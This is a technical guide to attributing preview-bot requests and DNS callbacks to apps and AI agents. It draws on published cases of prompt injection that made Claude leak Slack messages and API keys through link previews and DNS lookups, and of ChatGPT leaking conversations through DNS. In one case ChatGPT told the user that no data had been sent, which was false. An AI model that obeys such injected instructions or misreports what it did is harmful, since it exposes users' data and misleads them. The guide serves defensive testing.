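In each app, Popa sent the page's address from one Android phone to another and opened the message on the second phone. He repeated this in group chats, in the desktop version if it worked and showed previews, and in both encrypted and ordinary chats if the app offered previews in both. He ran each case twice to check whether the requests were consistent. Some apps did not request the page again when he resent the same address, so he sometimes had to change the preview picture or add `index.html` to the address.

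He then read the server's log in three steps:

1. He checked whether the source address belonged to the sender, the recipient, everyone in the chat or a server.
2. He searched the user agent for the name of the app, its version and the model of the phone.
3. He counted the requests and looked for other clues, such as how many people had received the link.

The first step cannot distinguish between devices that share an IP address. In the log for the app imo, both test phones have the address 92.110.122.85, presumably because they shared an internet connection. The same address appears for every other app that fetched the page from a user's device. Popa also relied on the timing of the requests. A tester can avoid sharing an address by putting the two devices on different networks.

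### Which apps used a server

Five apps fetched the page from the sender's device and ten used a server. The app imo fetched it from the phones of both the sender and the recipients. The table gives the user agents of the phone versions.

| App in 2020 | Fetcher | Name in the user agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Sender's device | `WhatsApp`, with no version |
| WhatsApp | Sender's device | `WhatsApp/2.20.205.16 A` |
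| Viber | Sender's device | `Viber` |
| Wickr | Sender's device | Safari on a Mac, then `facebookexternalhit/1.1 Facebot Twitterbot/1.0` |
| Wire | Sender's device | Chrome 41 on Linux |
| imo | Sender's and recipients' devices | Android version and phone model, then `Mozilla` in a second request |
| Google Messages | Server | Chrome 56 on Linux, then `Google` |
| Line | Server | `facebookexternalhit/1.1;line-poker/1.0` |
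| Telegram | Server | `TelegramBot (like TwitterBot)` |
| Discord | Server | `Discordbot/2.0` |
| Instagram | Server | `facebookexternalhit/1.1` |
| Facebook Messenger | Server | `facebookexternalhit/1.1` |
| KakaoTalk | Server | `facebookexternalhit/1.1; kakaotalk-scrap/1.0` |
| Skype | Server | `SkypeUriPreview Preview/0.5` |
| Slack | Server | `Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0` |
| Snapchat | Server | `AppEngine-Google`, then `snapchat-proxy` |

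Google Messages, Line and Telegram fetched previews from a server even though they offer end-to-end encryption, which stops the operator from reading messages. Popa had expected such apps to avoid this. Telegram's requests looked the same in its encrypted secret chats as in ordinary ones. The operators therefore learned which links people shared in chats that the operators were not supposed to be able to read. Fetching the preview from the sender's device keeps the link from the operator but reveals the sender's IP address to the website.

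WhatsApp's desktop version passed messages through the user's phone at the time, so the preview request came from the phone's connection even when the laptop used a VPN. A tester who had recorded only the laptop's public address would have found no match for the request.

imo exposed the most. Each phone that opened the message contacted the website and disclosed its model and Android version, so one link in a group chat could have collected the IP address of everyone who read it.

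These results are for app versions from late 2020. Signal, Viber and Wickr may behave differently now, so a tester should record a preview from the version under test.

### Names that pointed to the wrong app

Signal's requests in Popa's log had a user agent that named WhatsApp, so someone reading the log without his notes would have attributed them to WhatsApp. The only difference was that WhatsApp's own requests included a version number. Signal may have copied a well-known name because some websites provide preview tags only to bots they recognise. That would also explain why Telegram's bot described itself as "like TwitterBot". Popa suggests that Signal used the name because the two apps share an encryption algorithm, but encryption does not determine the user agent.

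Five apps sent requests with `facebookexternalhit`, the name of Facebook's preview bot, in the user agent, but Facebook owned only two of them. Line and KakaoTalk added their own names after it. Wickr added the names of two more bots, Facebot and Twitterbot, but not its own. Wickr's request came from the sender's phone, so anyone who trusted the user agent would have looked for a server at Facebook or Twitter and missed that the sender was exposed.

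Viber's desktop app looked like Chrome 83 on Windows, and Popa found nothing in its user agent that identified it as Viber. The string does contain `QtWebEngine/5.15.2`, the name and version of a browser component that developers build into desktop programs, which suggests that the request came from an app. Wire's phone app looked like Chrome 41 on a Linux computer, although other phones in the study had Chrome 86 or 87. A tester could easily mistake either app's request for one from a person opening the page.

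Popa's server logged only the referrer and the user agent, so the thesis cannot show whether the other headers matched these names. A copied name also does not prove that the sender was trying to evade a block, as Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of doing.

Snapchat's request came from App Engine, Google's service for hosting other companies' software. Looking up the network's owner would have led to Google, but the user agent identified the customer as Snapchat.

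Instagram and Facebook Messenger sent identical user agents. Popa told them apart by source address, since only Messenger's requests came from addresses beginning 31.13.103. Facebook ran both apps on shared preview servers, so a few requests are too little evidence for a general rule.

### Why the number of requests can mislead

Popa also concluded that the number of requests distinguished the phone and desktop versions of several apps. WhatsApp, for example, made one request from the phone and three from the desktop.

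Most of the extra desktop lines in his log have the status 302, meaning his server redirected the client to another address. Excluding those lines, the phone and desktop versions of Discord, KakaoTalk, Skype, Slack and WhatsApp made the same number of requests. The difference therefore probably came from how the server handled the address in each trial, not from the app.

Line made four requests for a link in an ordinary chat and six for one in an encrypted chat. Popa treats this as a way to tell the two kinds of chat apart, but with two trials of each, the difference could have been chance.

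The number of requests also doesn't reliably show how many people received a link. Signal fetched the page each time someone sent the link in a chat, while Telegram never fetched it again, however long Popa waited. Only a special Telegram account, `@webpagebot`, could make Telegram refresh a preview. A tester who reuses an address in Telegram may get no callback even though the agent has posted it again.

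### How a click differs from a preview

A click on a link usually leaves a different log entry from the preview fetch. When Popa opened the link inside Facebook Messenger, the user agent described a phone browser and included `FB_IAB/Orca-Android`, which indicates Messenger's built-in browser. The referrer was `http://m.facebook.com/`. Line's built-in browser added `Line/10.20.1/IAB`.

Both clicks came from the user's own connection, while both apps had fetched their previews from a server. If the log shows a preview bot first and a phone browser a few minutes later, someone probably posted the link and someone else then opened it. For an app such as Signal, which fetched previews from the sender's phone, the source address may not distinguish a preview from a click.

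### Slack's three robots

Slack uses three robots for web requests, each with its own user agent:

- `Slackbot-LinkExpanding` fetches pages that people link to in messages. It looks for preview tags and also fetches any picture, video or audio file that the tags refer to.
- `Slack-ImgProxy` fetches and stores images posted in channels.
- `Slackbot` makes all other requests, such as calls to services that a company has connected to Slack.

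Popa's desktop test on 5 December 2020 recorded two of them. The entries are shortened here:

```
12:43:31  54.164.7.236  GET /             302  Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0
12:43:31  54.164.7.236  GET /             206  Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0
12:43:32  54.164.7.236  GET /favicon.ico  404  Slackbot 1.0
```

All three lines come from one message. In the first line, Popa's server redirected the request. The second has the status 206, which a server sends when the client asks for only part of a file. This fits Slack's documentation, which says the robot uses the Range header to download as little of a page as possible. Popa's page was so short that the part Slack requested seems to have covered all of it. In the third line, the general-purpose robot asked for the site's icon, which did not exist.

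The thesis text attributes the source address to KakaoTalk. This is apparently a mistake, since the user agents belong to Slack, and KakaoTalk's own requests came from other addresses.

A listener that records the Range header can use it as supporting evidence that a request came from Slack, but a 206 response is not proof, because Facebook's preview bot received 206 responses too. Because Slack uses range requests, it may never download the end of a long page, so testers should put anything they want the bot to read near the top.

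Slack stores the responses for about 30 minutes and shares them across its service. If someone in another company's workspace posted the same address ten minutes earlier, the tester's message may produce no callback. Using a new token for each message avoids this, as it does for images that Camo has stored. Slack also ignores `robots.txt` because it says its robots act for a person and do not follow links. A listener that disallows all crawlers should still receive Slack's requests.

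Bellingcat's *How To Blow Your Online Cover With URL Previews* (2019) reports a different source for Slack's requests. In that test, a request with the user agent `Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0` arrived from the public IP address of the tester's office, with both the phone and the desktop app. Slack may have changed its design before Popa's test, or something about the office network may explain the result.

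Slack's current documentation, *Unfurling links in messages*, says that Slack's servers fetch the linked URLs. If a request bearing Slackbot's name came from the test computer's own IP address today, the sender would therefore more likely be another program using that name than Slack.

Bellingcat also found that WhatsApp treated links to a bare IP address differently from links to a domain name, while every other app tested showed previews for both. Giving the listener a domain name removes this possible reason for a missing callback.

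### Rehberger's log of a Slack preview

In 2024, Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explained how previews could leak data from an AI agent. Willison (2024) wrote that he had not thought of this kind of leak before.

Rehberger first posted a link to his own website through a Slack webhook, an address that lets a script post messages in a channel. His server logged a request from `Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0`. A few lines of Python had generated the message, so no language model was involved.

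A link in an agent's message would trigger the same kind of request. If a prompt injection had put private data in the link, Slack's servers would send that data to the attacker without anyone clicking.

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a 2025 case involving a Slack connector that Anthropic had published as an example MCP server. A company could configure the connector to let an agent post in only one private channel. Users might reasonably let the agent post without asking for approval, since only colleagues could read the messages.

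Link previews undermined that restriction. In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. A prompt injection in the document made Claude read the latest message in a different Slack channel and add it to a link in the summary. When Slack fetched the link to preview it, the message reached Rehberger's server. In another demonstration, hidden instructions in a source code file made Claude Code leak an API key from the developer's computer in the same way.

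If the link pointed to an image, all three Slack robots requested it, so one leak could look like three.

### PromptArmor's public test

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* invited people to test their own combinations of agent and chat app. Visitors to PromptArmor's test site, AITextRisk.com, got an agent to post a link to the site in a chat, then checked whether the site had received a preview request.

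The listener recorded which preview bot made the request and what data the address contained, which in PromptArmor's example was a name and an API key. The request did not show which agent wrote the link, so PromptArmor asked visitors to claim their log entries and name the agent. Visitors could also report combinations that produced no preview.

Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reproduces two charts of the results. One ranks the apps that most often previewed AI-generated addresses, and the other sorts the reported combinations into risky and safe. Apostol names Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the risky ones, along with Slack and certain bots. PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through chat apps, was exposed by default when used through Telegram.

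The first chart uses the listener's own records, which are good evidence that an app fetches previews. But its ranking depends on which apps visitors chose to test, so a popular app could rank above another that leaks just as readily. The listener would also have recorded the same request if a visitor had pasted a test link by hand.

The second chart depends on what visitors reported, so a claim that a particular agent wrote a link is only as reliable as the visitor who made it. Reports of safe combinations are even less reliable, because the listener has no record to check them against. The listener may have received no request because the app had previews turned off, the agent refused to write the link, or the platform reused a stored preview.

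### From the preview bot to the agent

The name Slackbot identifies only the chat platform, because Slack uses the same robot for links from people, scripts and agents. The user agent in Rehberger's webhook test, for example, would also have been consistent with an attack on an AI agent. The request does not identify the workspace either. Slack says it proxies images partly to hide referrers, which can contain team and project names.

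If a tester puts a different token in the link for each agent and channel, the token in the callback identifies the test that produced the link.

The tester can also search the chat for the token. Unlike a transparent image in a chatbot's answer, a posted link normally stays in the channel, and the message shows which account posted it and when. An agent that acts under its user's identity, as Cowork does when it sends mail, may post under the user's name. The agent's activity log would then be better evidence, if it records the agent's messages.

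As a control, the tester can manually post a link with a new token in the same channel. If this produces a matching request, the fetcher is the platform's ordinary preview bot. If only the agent's link produces a request, the agent may have opened the page itself, perhaps to check the link before posting it.

Testers can also cause a false alarm by pasting the full address from the log into Slack to show a colleague. Slack may fetch it, creating a second callback with the same token and private phrase. Leaving off the `https://` should prevent this, because Slack says it unfurls only complete addresses.

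### Who is exposed when an agent posts the link

A person who pastes a link has usually seen the address and decided to share it. An agent can put anything it has access to into a link, and the preview request may send that data to the linked server before the user reads the message.

| Fetcher | Exposed when a person posts the link | Exposed when a manipulated agent posts it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's device | Sender's IP address | Private data and the IP address of the machine that runs the agent's chat client |
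| Recipient's device | IP address of each person who opens the message | Private data and the IP address of each person who opens the message |
| Platform's server | No user's IP address | Private data |

When an agent sends the link, the "sender's device" may be the user's laptop or a rented server that runs the agent. A rented server's source address leads to a hosting company and reveals little about the user. The user is now a recipient, so an app that fetched previews from recipients' devices, as imo did in 2020, would expose the IP addresses of the user and everyone else in the group.

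The leaked data may not belong to the user. In Rehberger's demonstration with Claude Desktop, the leaked message came from a channel where other people could have posted.

The user's employer can search its Slack messages for the attacker's host name, even though Slack's preview request does not cross the employer's network. This works less well if the employer does not yet know the name. Rehberger notes that attackers can use invisible characters to hide the data in a link, so the message may look harmless to anyone reading the channel.

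### Who has to turn previews off

Restrictions on the AI company's own fetcher do not help here. OpenAI's Safe Url check and Anthropic's limits on Claude's web fetch tool apply when those services open a page, but Slack decides for itself whether to fetch a link in a message. The developer who connects the agent to Slack can tell it not to, with two settings on each message:

```
"unfurl_links": false,
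"unfurl_media": false
```

`unfurl_links` controls previews of text pages, and `unfurl_media` controls previews of images, video and audio. Developers need to turn off both, because Slack has to fetch an address to learn what type of content it holds. Turning off only `unfurl_media` can hide an image preview without preventing the request that leaks the data.

For the same reason, a missing preview does not prove that Slack made no request. Slack says it unfurls all links by default, yet in one of its examples a link to a text page does not unfurl unless the developer sets `unfurl_links` to true. Slack also never unfurls a link whose visible label repeats part of the address, such as `example.com` for `http://example.com`, but it does not say whether its servers still fetch the page. The listener's log is therefore more reliable evidence of a request than what appears in the channel.

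Slack now advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages from a language model. Previews remain on by default, so each developer has to know about the risk and change the settings. Anthropic's example connector left previews on. Rehberger reported the problem on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the connector two days later, though he could not tell whether his report was the reason. People were still downloading the connector more than 14,000 times a week, but Anthropic planned no fix, so anyone who kept using it had to add the two settings that disable previews.

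OpenClaw's *Telegram*, the documentation for its Telegram connection, says that link previews are on by default and that users can turn them off with `channels.telegram.linkPreview: false`. PromptArmor recommends this setting and says that data no longer reached its test site afterwards. The documentation describes the setting's effect only for rich text, an optional message format that is off by default, so testers should check the setting with the format they use.

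OpenClaw has an option, off by default, to post an answer in Telegram while the model is still writing it and edit the message as more text arrives. With this option on, Telegram might fetch an unfinished link, and the listener would receive only the first part of the data. A tester who sees a shortened phrase should check whether this option is on before concluding that the agent leaked only part of the phrase.

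Administrators can limit which agents get into a workspace. *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, a Slack guide by Kemple updated in April 2026, recommends requiring approval for every new app and giving each one only the permissions it needs. It lists `chat:write`, which lets an app post messages, among the low-risk permissions that a company can always allow. In Rehberger's attack, however, once the agent had read the data, it needed only permission to post to send it out. The guide does not mention link previews, so administrators who follow it should also check whether an app disables them before approving it.

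Apostol writes that PromptArmor places most of the responsibility on the chat platforms. In its own post, PromptArmor divides it more evenly, asking chat apps to offer preview settings and agent developers to use them or pass the choice on to users. It also wants platforms to let customers turn off previews for a whole channel. That setting would have protected users of Anthropic's archived connector without a change to its code.

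To check a fix, the tester can have the agent post two links with different tokens, the first with previews enabled and the second with previews disabled. If only the first produces a callback, the setting works for that type of message. But the second link still contains the private data, so clicking it would leak the data.

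## DNS lookups from code that an assistant runs

Slack's preview bot leaves a web request with a user agent. Code that an assistant runs can leave much less. In two reported flaws, one in Claude Code and one in ChatGPT, an outside server received private data through DNS lookups alone. This is an invented log entry for a lookup:

```
Time            2026-12-02 15:20:04 UTC
Source address  198.51.100.53
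Name            q4vz81.listener.example
Record type     A
Client subnet   (absent)
```

The token is `q4vz81`, and record type A means that the sender wanted an IPv4 address.

### How a lookup reaches the listener

To record lookups, the tester has to run the name server for the listener's domain. Suppose a program on a laptop tries to contact `q4vz81.listener.example`:

1. The program asks the laptop's operating system for the IP address. The system's stub resolver handles the question. In the definitions published by the RFC Editor, a stub resolver cannot do the whole lookup itself and depends on another resolver.
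2. The stub resolver passes the question to the resolver in the laptop's network settings. According to Cloudflare's *FAQ*, the internet provider or the office's network administrator usually chooses this one. It may be a router or office server that only forwards the question.
3. A recursive resolver does the searching. It asks a root server where to find the servers for `.example`, then asks one of those where to find the name server for `listener.example`.
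4. The recursive resolver asks the listener's name server for the full name, and the listener records the query.
5. The answer goes back to the program, which can then try to connect to the address.

Only the recursive resolver contacts the listener, so the source address in the listener's log is the resolver's, not the laptop's. *Client Subnet in DNS Queries* (Contavalli, van der Gaast and colleagues, 2016) says this is true of most queries. In the invented entry, the resolver at 198.51.100.53 could serve one office or an internet provider's millions of customers.

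The source address of a DNS lookup is also easier to fake than a web request's. DNS queries usually travel over UDP, which lacks TCP's opening handshake, and Contavalli and colleagues note that forging a UDP packet's source address is simple. Someone who had seen the planted name could therefore make a query appear to come from any network. The tester can guard against this by having the name server mark its reply as truncated. A genuine resolver should then repeat the query over TCP, but a forger won't receive the reply.

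### What a lookup proves on its own

A lookup proves that some system resolved the name, but the connection in step 5 is a separate event and may never happen. *External service interaction (DNS)*, a help page from PortSwigger, the maker of Burp, gives two reasons why a lookup may arrive without the expected request. A network filter may have blocked the connection, or the system may look up names without trying to connect. The log entry is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show that anything attempted a web connection or that the network would have allowed one.

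Security scanners often rely on DNS lookups because networks block them less often than other traffic. Rapid7 (2022) gives this reason for using them to detect Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. Rapid7 argues that a lookup at least proves Log4j was about to act on the test text, but this holds only if nothing else resolved the name. PortSwigger lists several systems that might, including firewalls, email link scanners and analytics software that reads server logs. In a test of an AI assistant, a security tool that scans the planted file could cause a lookup before the assistant opens it.

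DNS requests may also come from the tester's own computer. Chris (2017) complained on Burp's user forum, in *External service interaction (DNS) false positives*, that every DNS request behind a large batch of findings had come from the machine running the scanner.

As with web requests, the evidence is much stronger if the name being looked up contains a phrase from a private file. A firewall that blocks only the web connection acts too late, because the DNS lookup has already sent the phrase. Ordinary DNS is also unencrypted, so the operators of the resolvers and networks along the way may be able to read the phrase.

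### When the log shows part of the client's network

Some recursive resolvers add a field called EDNS Client Subnet, which contains part of the address the query came from, so that large websites can direct people to a nearby server. Contavalli and colleagues recommend including only the first 24 bits of an IPv4 address or the first 56 bits of an IPv6 address. For a laptop whose public address is 203.0.113.45, the listener would record `203.0.113.0/24`, a block of 256 addresses. That is often enough to recognise an office network or a cloud company, but not a particular machine.

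The EDNS Client Subnet field is often missing. Contavalli and colleagues advise turning it off by default for privacy reasons, and Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, sends it only to one debugging domain. According to Google's *EDNS Client Subnet (ECS) Guidelines*, its public resolver tests whether each name server supports the field and may stop sending it to those that don't. A simple listener may therefore never receive it.

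A tester who wants the field needs a name server that includes a matching field in its replies. Google recommends giving the server a new IP address, because Google may take a very long time to detect that an old one has added support. The field is only supporting evidence, since any client or resolver can put a false network in it.

### Public resolvers

Google's public resolver also makes the source address harder to interpret. Users send queries to 8.8.8.8, but Google contacts name servers from other addresses. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists those address ranges, each with the code of the nearest airport, and Google updates the list weekly.

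A message on a mailing list run by RIPE (2025), the internet registry for Europe, describes a measurement device whose resolver was 10.5.21.3, a private address. When the writer used the device to look up a name that reports where queries come from, the answer was 172.217.32.208, a Google address. The local resolver had presumably forwarded the query to Google. A tester who saw that address in a log and checked only its owner might wrongly suspect Gemini.

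Google's current list places 172.217.32.208 in a range marked `mel`, for Melbourne. That is the resolver's location, and the device could have been elsewhere. Cloudflare refers people to the list of all its IP addresses, so a match there does not show that the query came from its public resolver.

### Caching and browser prefetching

Recursive resolvers usually store answers for a period set by the domain's owner. If two programs look up the same name through the same resolver within that period, the listener may record only the first lookup. Resolvers can also store the fact that a name does not exist, so returning an error from the name server does not avoid the problem. Setting a very short period helps, but some resolvers ignore it, so using a new token in the name for each attempt is more reliable.

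Browsers can look up names that nobody has visited. The Chromium Projects' *DNS Prefetching*, an old design document for the software behind Chrome, explains that the browser can resolve the names in a page's links in advance to save time. It warns that a link with a unique host name could reveal that someone had viewed the page, even if they never clicked the link.

By default, Chromium does not look up the hosts of links in advance on HTTPS pages, which include the main AI chat sites, but a page can turn this on. A page can also name a specific host for the browser to look up in advance. Chrome and Safari have supported this hint for years, and Firefox added it in June 2024, according to web-platform-dx's *&lt;link rel="dns-prefetch"&gt;*.

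The Chromium document describes two other behaviors that could mislead a tester. The browser looks up addresses it suggests while someone types in the address bar, and at startup it looks up the first ten domains from the previous session. A tester who opened the listener's page yesterday could therefore trigger a lookup this morning just by starting the browser. Reading the logs in a separate browser profile, and never opening the planted name in that profile, reduces this risk.

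### Claude Code on a developer's machine

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command, but in 2025 it had a list of supposedly safe commands that it ran without asking, and some of them could look up host names. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger put a prompt injection in a source code file and had Claude Code analyse the file. Claude Code read an API key from a settings file, then ran one of the listed commands with a host name that contained the key. The resulting lookup delivered the key to Rehberger's server.

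The listener could record the name, the time and the IP address of the resolver that sent the query. Rehberger doesn't give that address, but he ran the tool himself, so the lookup almost certainly began on his machine. The command in his demonstration also tries to contact the IP address that the lookup returns, though not with a web request. If the name resolved and no firewall blocked the traffic, a capture of all traffic to the server could have included the developer's public IP address, even though the server's web log would have been empty.

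The flaw exposed developers who used Claude Code on untrusted files, web pages or other outside material. Their API keys could have given an attacker access to other services. An employer could have logged or blocked the lookup if the computer used the company's resolver.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4 and reported the fix on 6 June. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Rehberger had suggested requiring approval for the commands that could make lookups, but the public reports do not describe exactly what Anthropic changed. Most users received the fix automatically. Anthropic later forced everyone on a version before 1.0.24 to update, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

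Rehberger also noticed that Claude refused requests to the domains of well-known security testing services, so if a listener at one of those services records nothing, that is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

### ChatGPT's code environment

ChatGPT runs Python code in a container, an isolated Linux environment on OpenAI's servers. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container blocked direct internet connections but allowed DNS lookups. A malicious prompt could make ChatGPT run code that leaked parts of the conversation through these lookups. A user might copy such a prompt from a website that advertised it as a productivity trick, or an attacker could build it into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that other people can use.

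In one demonstration, a custom GPT acted as a doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, and Check Point's server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. The listener's log is therefore better evidence for a tester than the assistant's account of what it did.

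The listener would have recorded the address of a resolver that served the container, but Check Point doesn't publish that address, so other testers can't compare it with their own logs. Check Point's server also sent commands in DNS replies, and the container ran them and returned the results. This is much better evidence of running code than a single lookup, because a scanner that only resolved the name would not have run the commands.

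The flaw exposed users' messages, uploaded files and ChatGPT's answers. The lookups did not start on users' computers, so the attacker did not learn their IP addresses and their employers could not block the lookups. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

Less than four weeks earlier, Willison (2026) found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that the container blocked web requests from Python and other user code. Package installers could still download software, but only through OpenAI's internal proxies. His result is consistent with Check Point's account of the blocked connections and shows how a test limited to web requests could have missed the leak.

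BeyondTrust (2026) reports that the same gap existed in a code-running service for AI agents on Amazon's cloud, in a mode Amazon had advertised as completely isolated. Amazon has since closed it. But haitmg.pl (2026), a personal blog, reports that lookups still got out in late April 2026 when customers connected the service to their own private cloud network without adding a DNS firewall. In that setup, customers have to block the lookups themselves.

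### Telling a laptop from a cloud sandbox

A product's name does not always show where its code ran. Claude Code, for example, can run on a laptop or a build server. The table lists the results to expect when the laptop uses a resolver that the tester controls.

| Evidence | Code on the laptop | Code in a cloud sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Network of the source address | The tester's resolver, or the one it forwards to | Usually a cloud company or a public resolver |
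| Client subnet, if present | Office or home network | Cloud company's network |
| Log of the tester's resolver | Contains the token | Does not contain the token |
| Name blocked at the tester's resolver | No callback | Callback still arrives |
| Process records on the laptop | Show the command | Do not show the command |

The source address is the weakest of these. A laptop and a sandbox may both use Google's public resolver, and a company may run its own resolver on a rented cloud machine. OpenAI's published address files aren't conclusive either, because they cover web fetchers and outside connections and may not list the resolver.

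Before the test, the tester can identify the laptop's resolver by opening a page on the listener with a new token. The lookup and the web request that follows share this token, which links the resolver's address to the laptop's public address. APNIC's *The resolvers we use* (2014) describes the same method on a much larger scale, using test addresses in online advertisements. The tester should repeat the lookup from the command line, because a browser may send its queries to a different resolver over an encrypted connection. The message on RIPE's list names several hosts that return the resolver's address, including `o-o.myaddr.l.google.com`.

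A resolver under the tester's control can identify the machine that sent a query. LevelBlue's *Digital canaries in a coal mine* shows a company DNS server's log of a query for a test name from 10.232.80.11, an internal address that would never appear in the listener's log. If the token appears in both logs within a second or so, the lookup almost certainly passed through the tester's network.

If the lookup appears in the listener's log but not in the local resolver's, the code probably ran somewhere other than the laptop. But a program on the laptop could have bypassed the resolver by using DNS over HTTPS, which hides lookups inside ordinary encrypted web traffic. To check, the tester can set the laptop's firewall to block all outgoing traffic except to the tester's resolver and the AI service, then repeat the test with a new token. If the new lookup still reaches the listener without appearing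 in the resolver's log, it probably came from the cloud.

Records on the laptop can connect the lookup to the assistant. An operating system log of new processes can show which command ran, when it started and whether Claude Code launched it. Claude Code can also keep its own audit records, but Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* notes that users have to turn them on. A tester who does so only after seeing a suspicious lookup will have no audit record of the command that caused it. For ChatGPT's container, the equivalent records are on OpenAI's servers, so an outside tester has to give OpenAI the token and the time of the lookup and ask the company to search its records.

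## Cloudflare and Perplexity: a dispute over who sent undeclared requests

A web request can be as hard to attribute as a DNS lookup when the sender does not give its real name. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose AI assistant uses web pages to answer questions, of labeling some of its requests as coming from an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed someone else's traffic to it.

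### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, so it can compare requests to many unrelated sites. Some of its customers had forbidden Perplexity's crawlers in `robots.txt` and blocked both of their declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They complained that Perplexity could still read their pages. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe the test Cloudflare then ran:

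1. They bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that had no public links.
2. On each site they forbade all crawlers in `robots.txt` and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers.
3. They asked Perplexity questions about the domains.
4. Perplexity answered with details of what the pages contained.

When the firewall blocked the declared crawler, a client identified as Chrome 124 on a Mac requested the pages instead. It used several IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched addresses and networks in response to the restrictions. When Cloudflare blocked this client too, Perplexity answered from other websites and gave less detail.

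Cloudflare repeated the test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched `robots.txt` and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the `robots.txt` rule and showed it a block page, and no other client followed. (OpenAI now says that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, so a test today could end differently.)

Across all the websites it serves, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day under Perplexity's declared name and 3 to 6 million under the Chrome name. On those figures, 11% to 23% of Perplexity's requests were undeclared. Cloudflare says it recognised them by "a combination of machine learning and network signals", but did not publish the signals. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared client.

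### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity responded in a post on X, quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. The company said the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated traffic from Browserbase, which runs browsers in the cloud for other companies. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. PC Gamer quotes a second explanation from Perplexity, that Cloudflare may have wanted publicity and used a customer's name to get it.

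Perplexity did not deny ignoring `robots.txt` when it fetches a page for a user, according to Fast Company Middle East. It argued that a website that shows a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person.

Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* names both Perplexity and Cloudflare and argues that agents will have to identify themselves for the internet to stay open. It neither confirms nor denies that the disputed traffic was Browserbase's.

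### What the new domains show

The new domains are good evidence about individual fetches. No search engine had a copy of the pages, so something must have downloaded them for Perplexity after Cloudflare set them up. Cloudflare had blocked the declared crawlers, so the remaining candidate is the client that identified itself as Chrome. The answers also lost detail once Cloudflare blocked that client, as expected if it had been supplying the content.

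This conclusion holds no matter who owned the machines. Perplexity says it sends some requests through Browserbase, so a Browserbase browser may have opened the test pages. Browserbase would then be the fetcher, but Perplexity's assistant would still be the trigger. Perplexity's point about Browserbase concerns the daily totals and doesn't explain how its assistant got the contents of the test pages.

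Cloudflare could have shown more clearly that the requests came from Perplexity. It does not give the number of domains or questions, or the times and source addresses of the requests. Scanners also find new domains by watching the lists of names that certificate authorities publish when they issue certificates, so an unrelated visitor with a Chrome user agent could have requested a page during the test. To rule this out, a tester can show each visitor a different random word, much as Seiden and colleagues did, and check which one the assistant repeats.

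### What the daily totals show

The totals rest on weaker evidence. Cloudflare had not asked Perplexity a question before each of those millions of requests, so it presumably identified them by features they shared with the requests in its test. If Browserbase's browsers had sent the test requests, those features could also match requests from Browserbase's other customers. Perplexity's 45,000 requests would then be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower figure and 0.75% of its higher one.

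Cloudflare also says that its bot detection scored all of the undeclared traffic as automated and that none of it passed the challenges Cloudflare uses to stop bots. This is evidence that software sent the requests, but it doesn't show whose software, because Browserbase's other customers run software too.

Both companies could be partly right. Perplexity's assistant probably did cause undeclared fetches of the test pages, but an unknown share of the daily total may have come from other companies. Perplexity's and Browserbase's records could show how large that share was.

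### Fingerprints of the connection

When a client gives a false name, the way it connects can still reveal what software it is. One clue comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Before encryption begins, the client sends a Client Hello message listing the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) explains that the content and order of these lists depend on the client and its TLS library.

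JA3 and JA4, two common tools, shorten the Client Hello to a fingerprint that testers can compare across logs. JA3 computes a hash (a short code) from the TLS version, encryption methods, extensions and some other settings. Chrome now shuffles the order of its TLS extensions, so the same browser would get a different JA3 fingerprint on each connection. JA4 solves this by sorting the extensions first.

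HTTP/2, a newer version of the web protocol, provides another fingerprint. At the start of a connection the client sends its settings, such as how much data it will accept at once. A format developed at Akamai, a content delivery company, combines four things:

- the values in the client's SETTINGS message
- the amount by which the client first raises its limit on incoming data
- any priorities it assigns to requests
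- the order in which it sends the method, host, scheme and path

Suppose a programmer sets a Python script's user agent to that of Chrome 150. The script's networking library still writes the Client Hello and the HTTP/2 settings, and these will usually differ from Chrome's. The tester can send requests to the listener from a real copy of Chrome 150 and from a few common libraries, then see which the suspicious request matches. According to *Whose Agent Are You?*, earlier researchers used this kind of mismatch to uncover large numbers of bots posing as browsers.

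A reverse proxy in front of the listener hides the client's fingerprint as well as its address. An ordinary access log doesn't contain the fingerprint, so the tester needs either a capture of the network traffic or a server that records the Client Hello.

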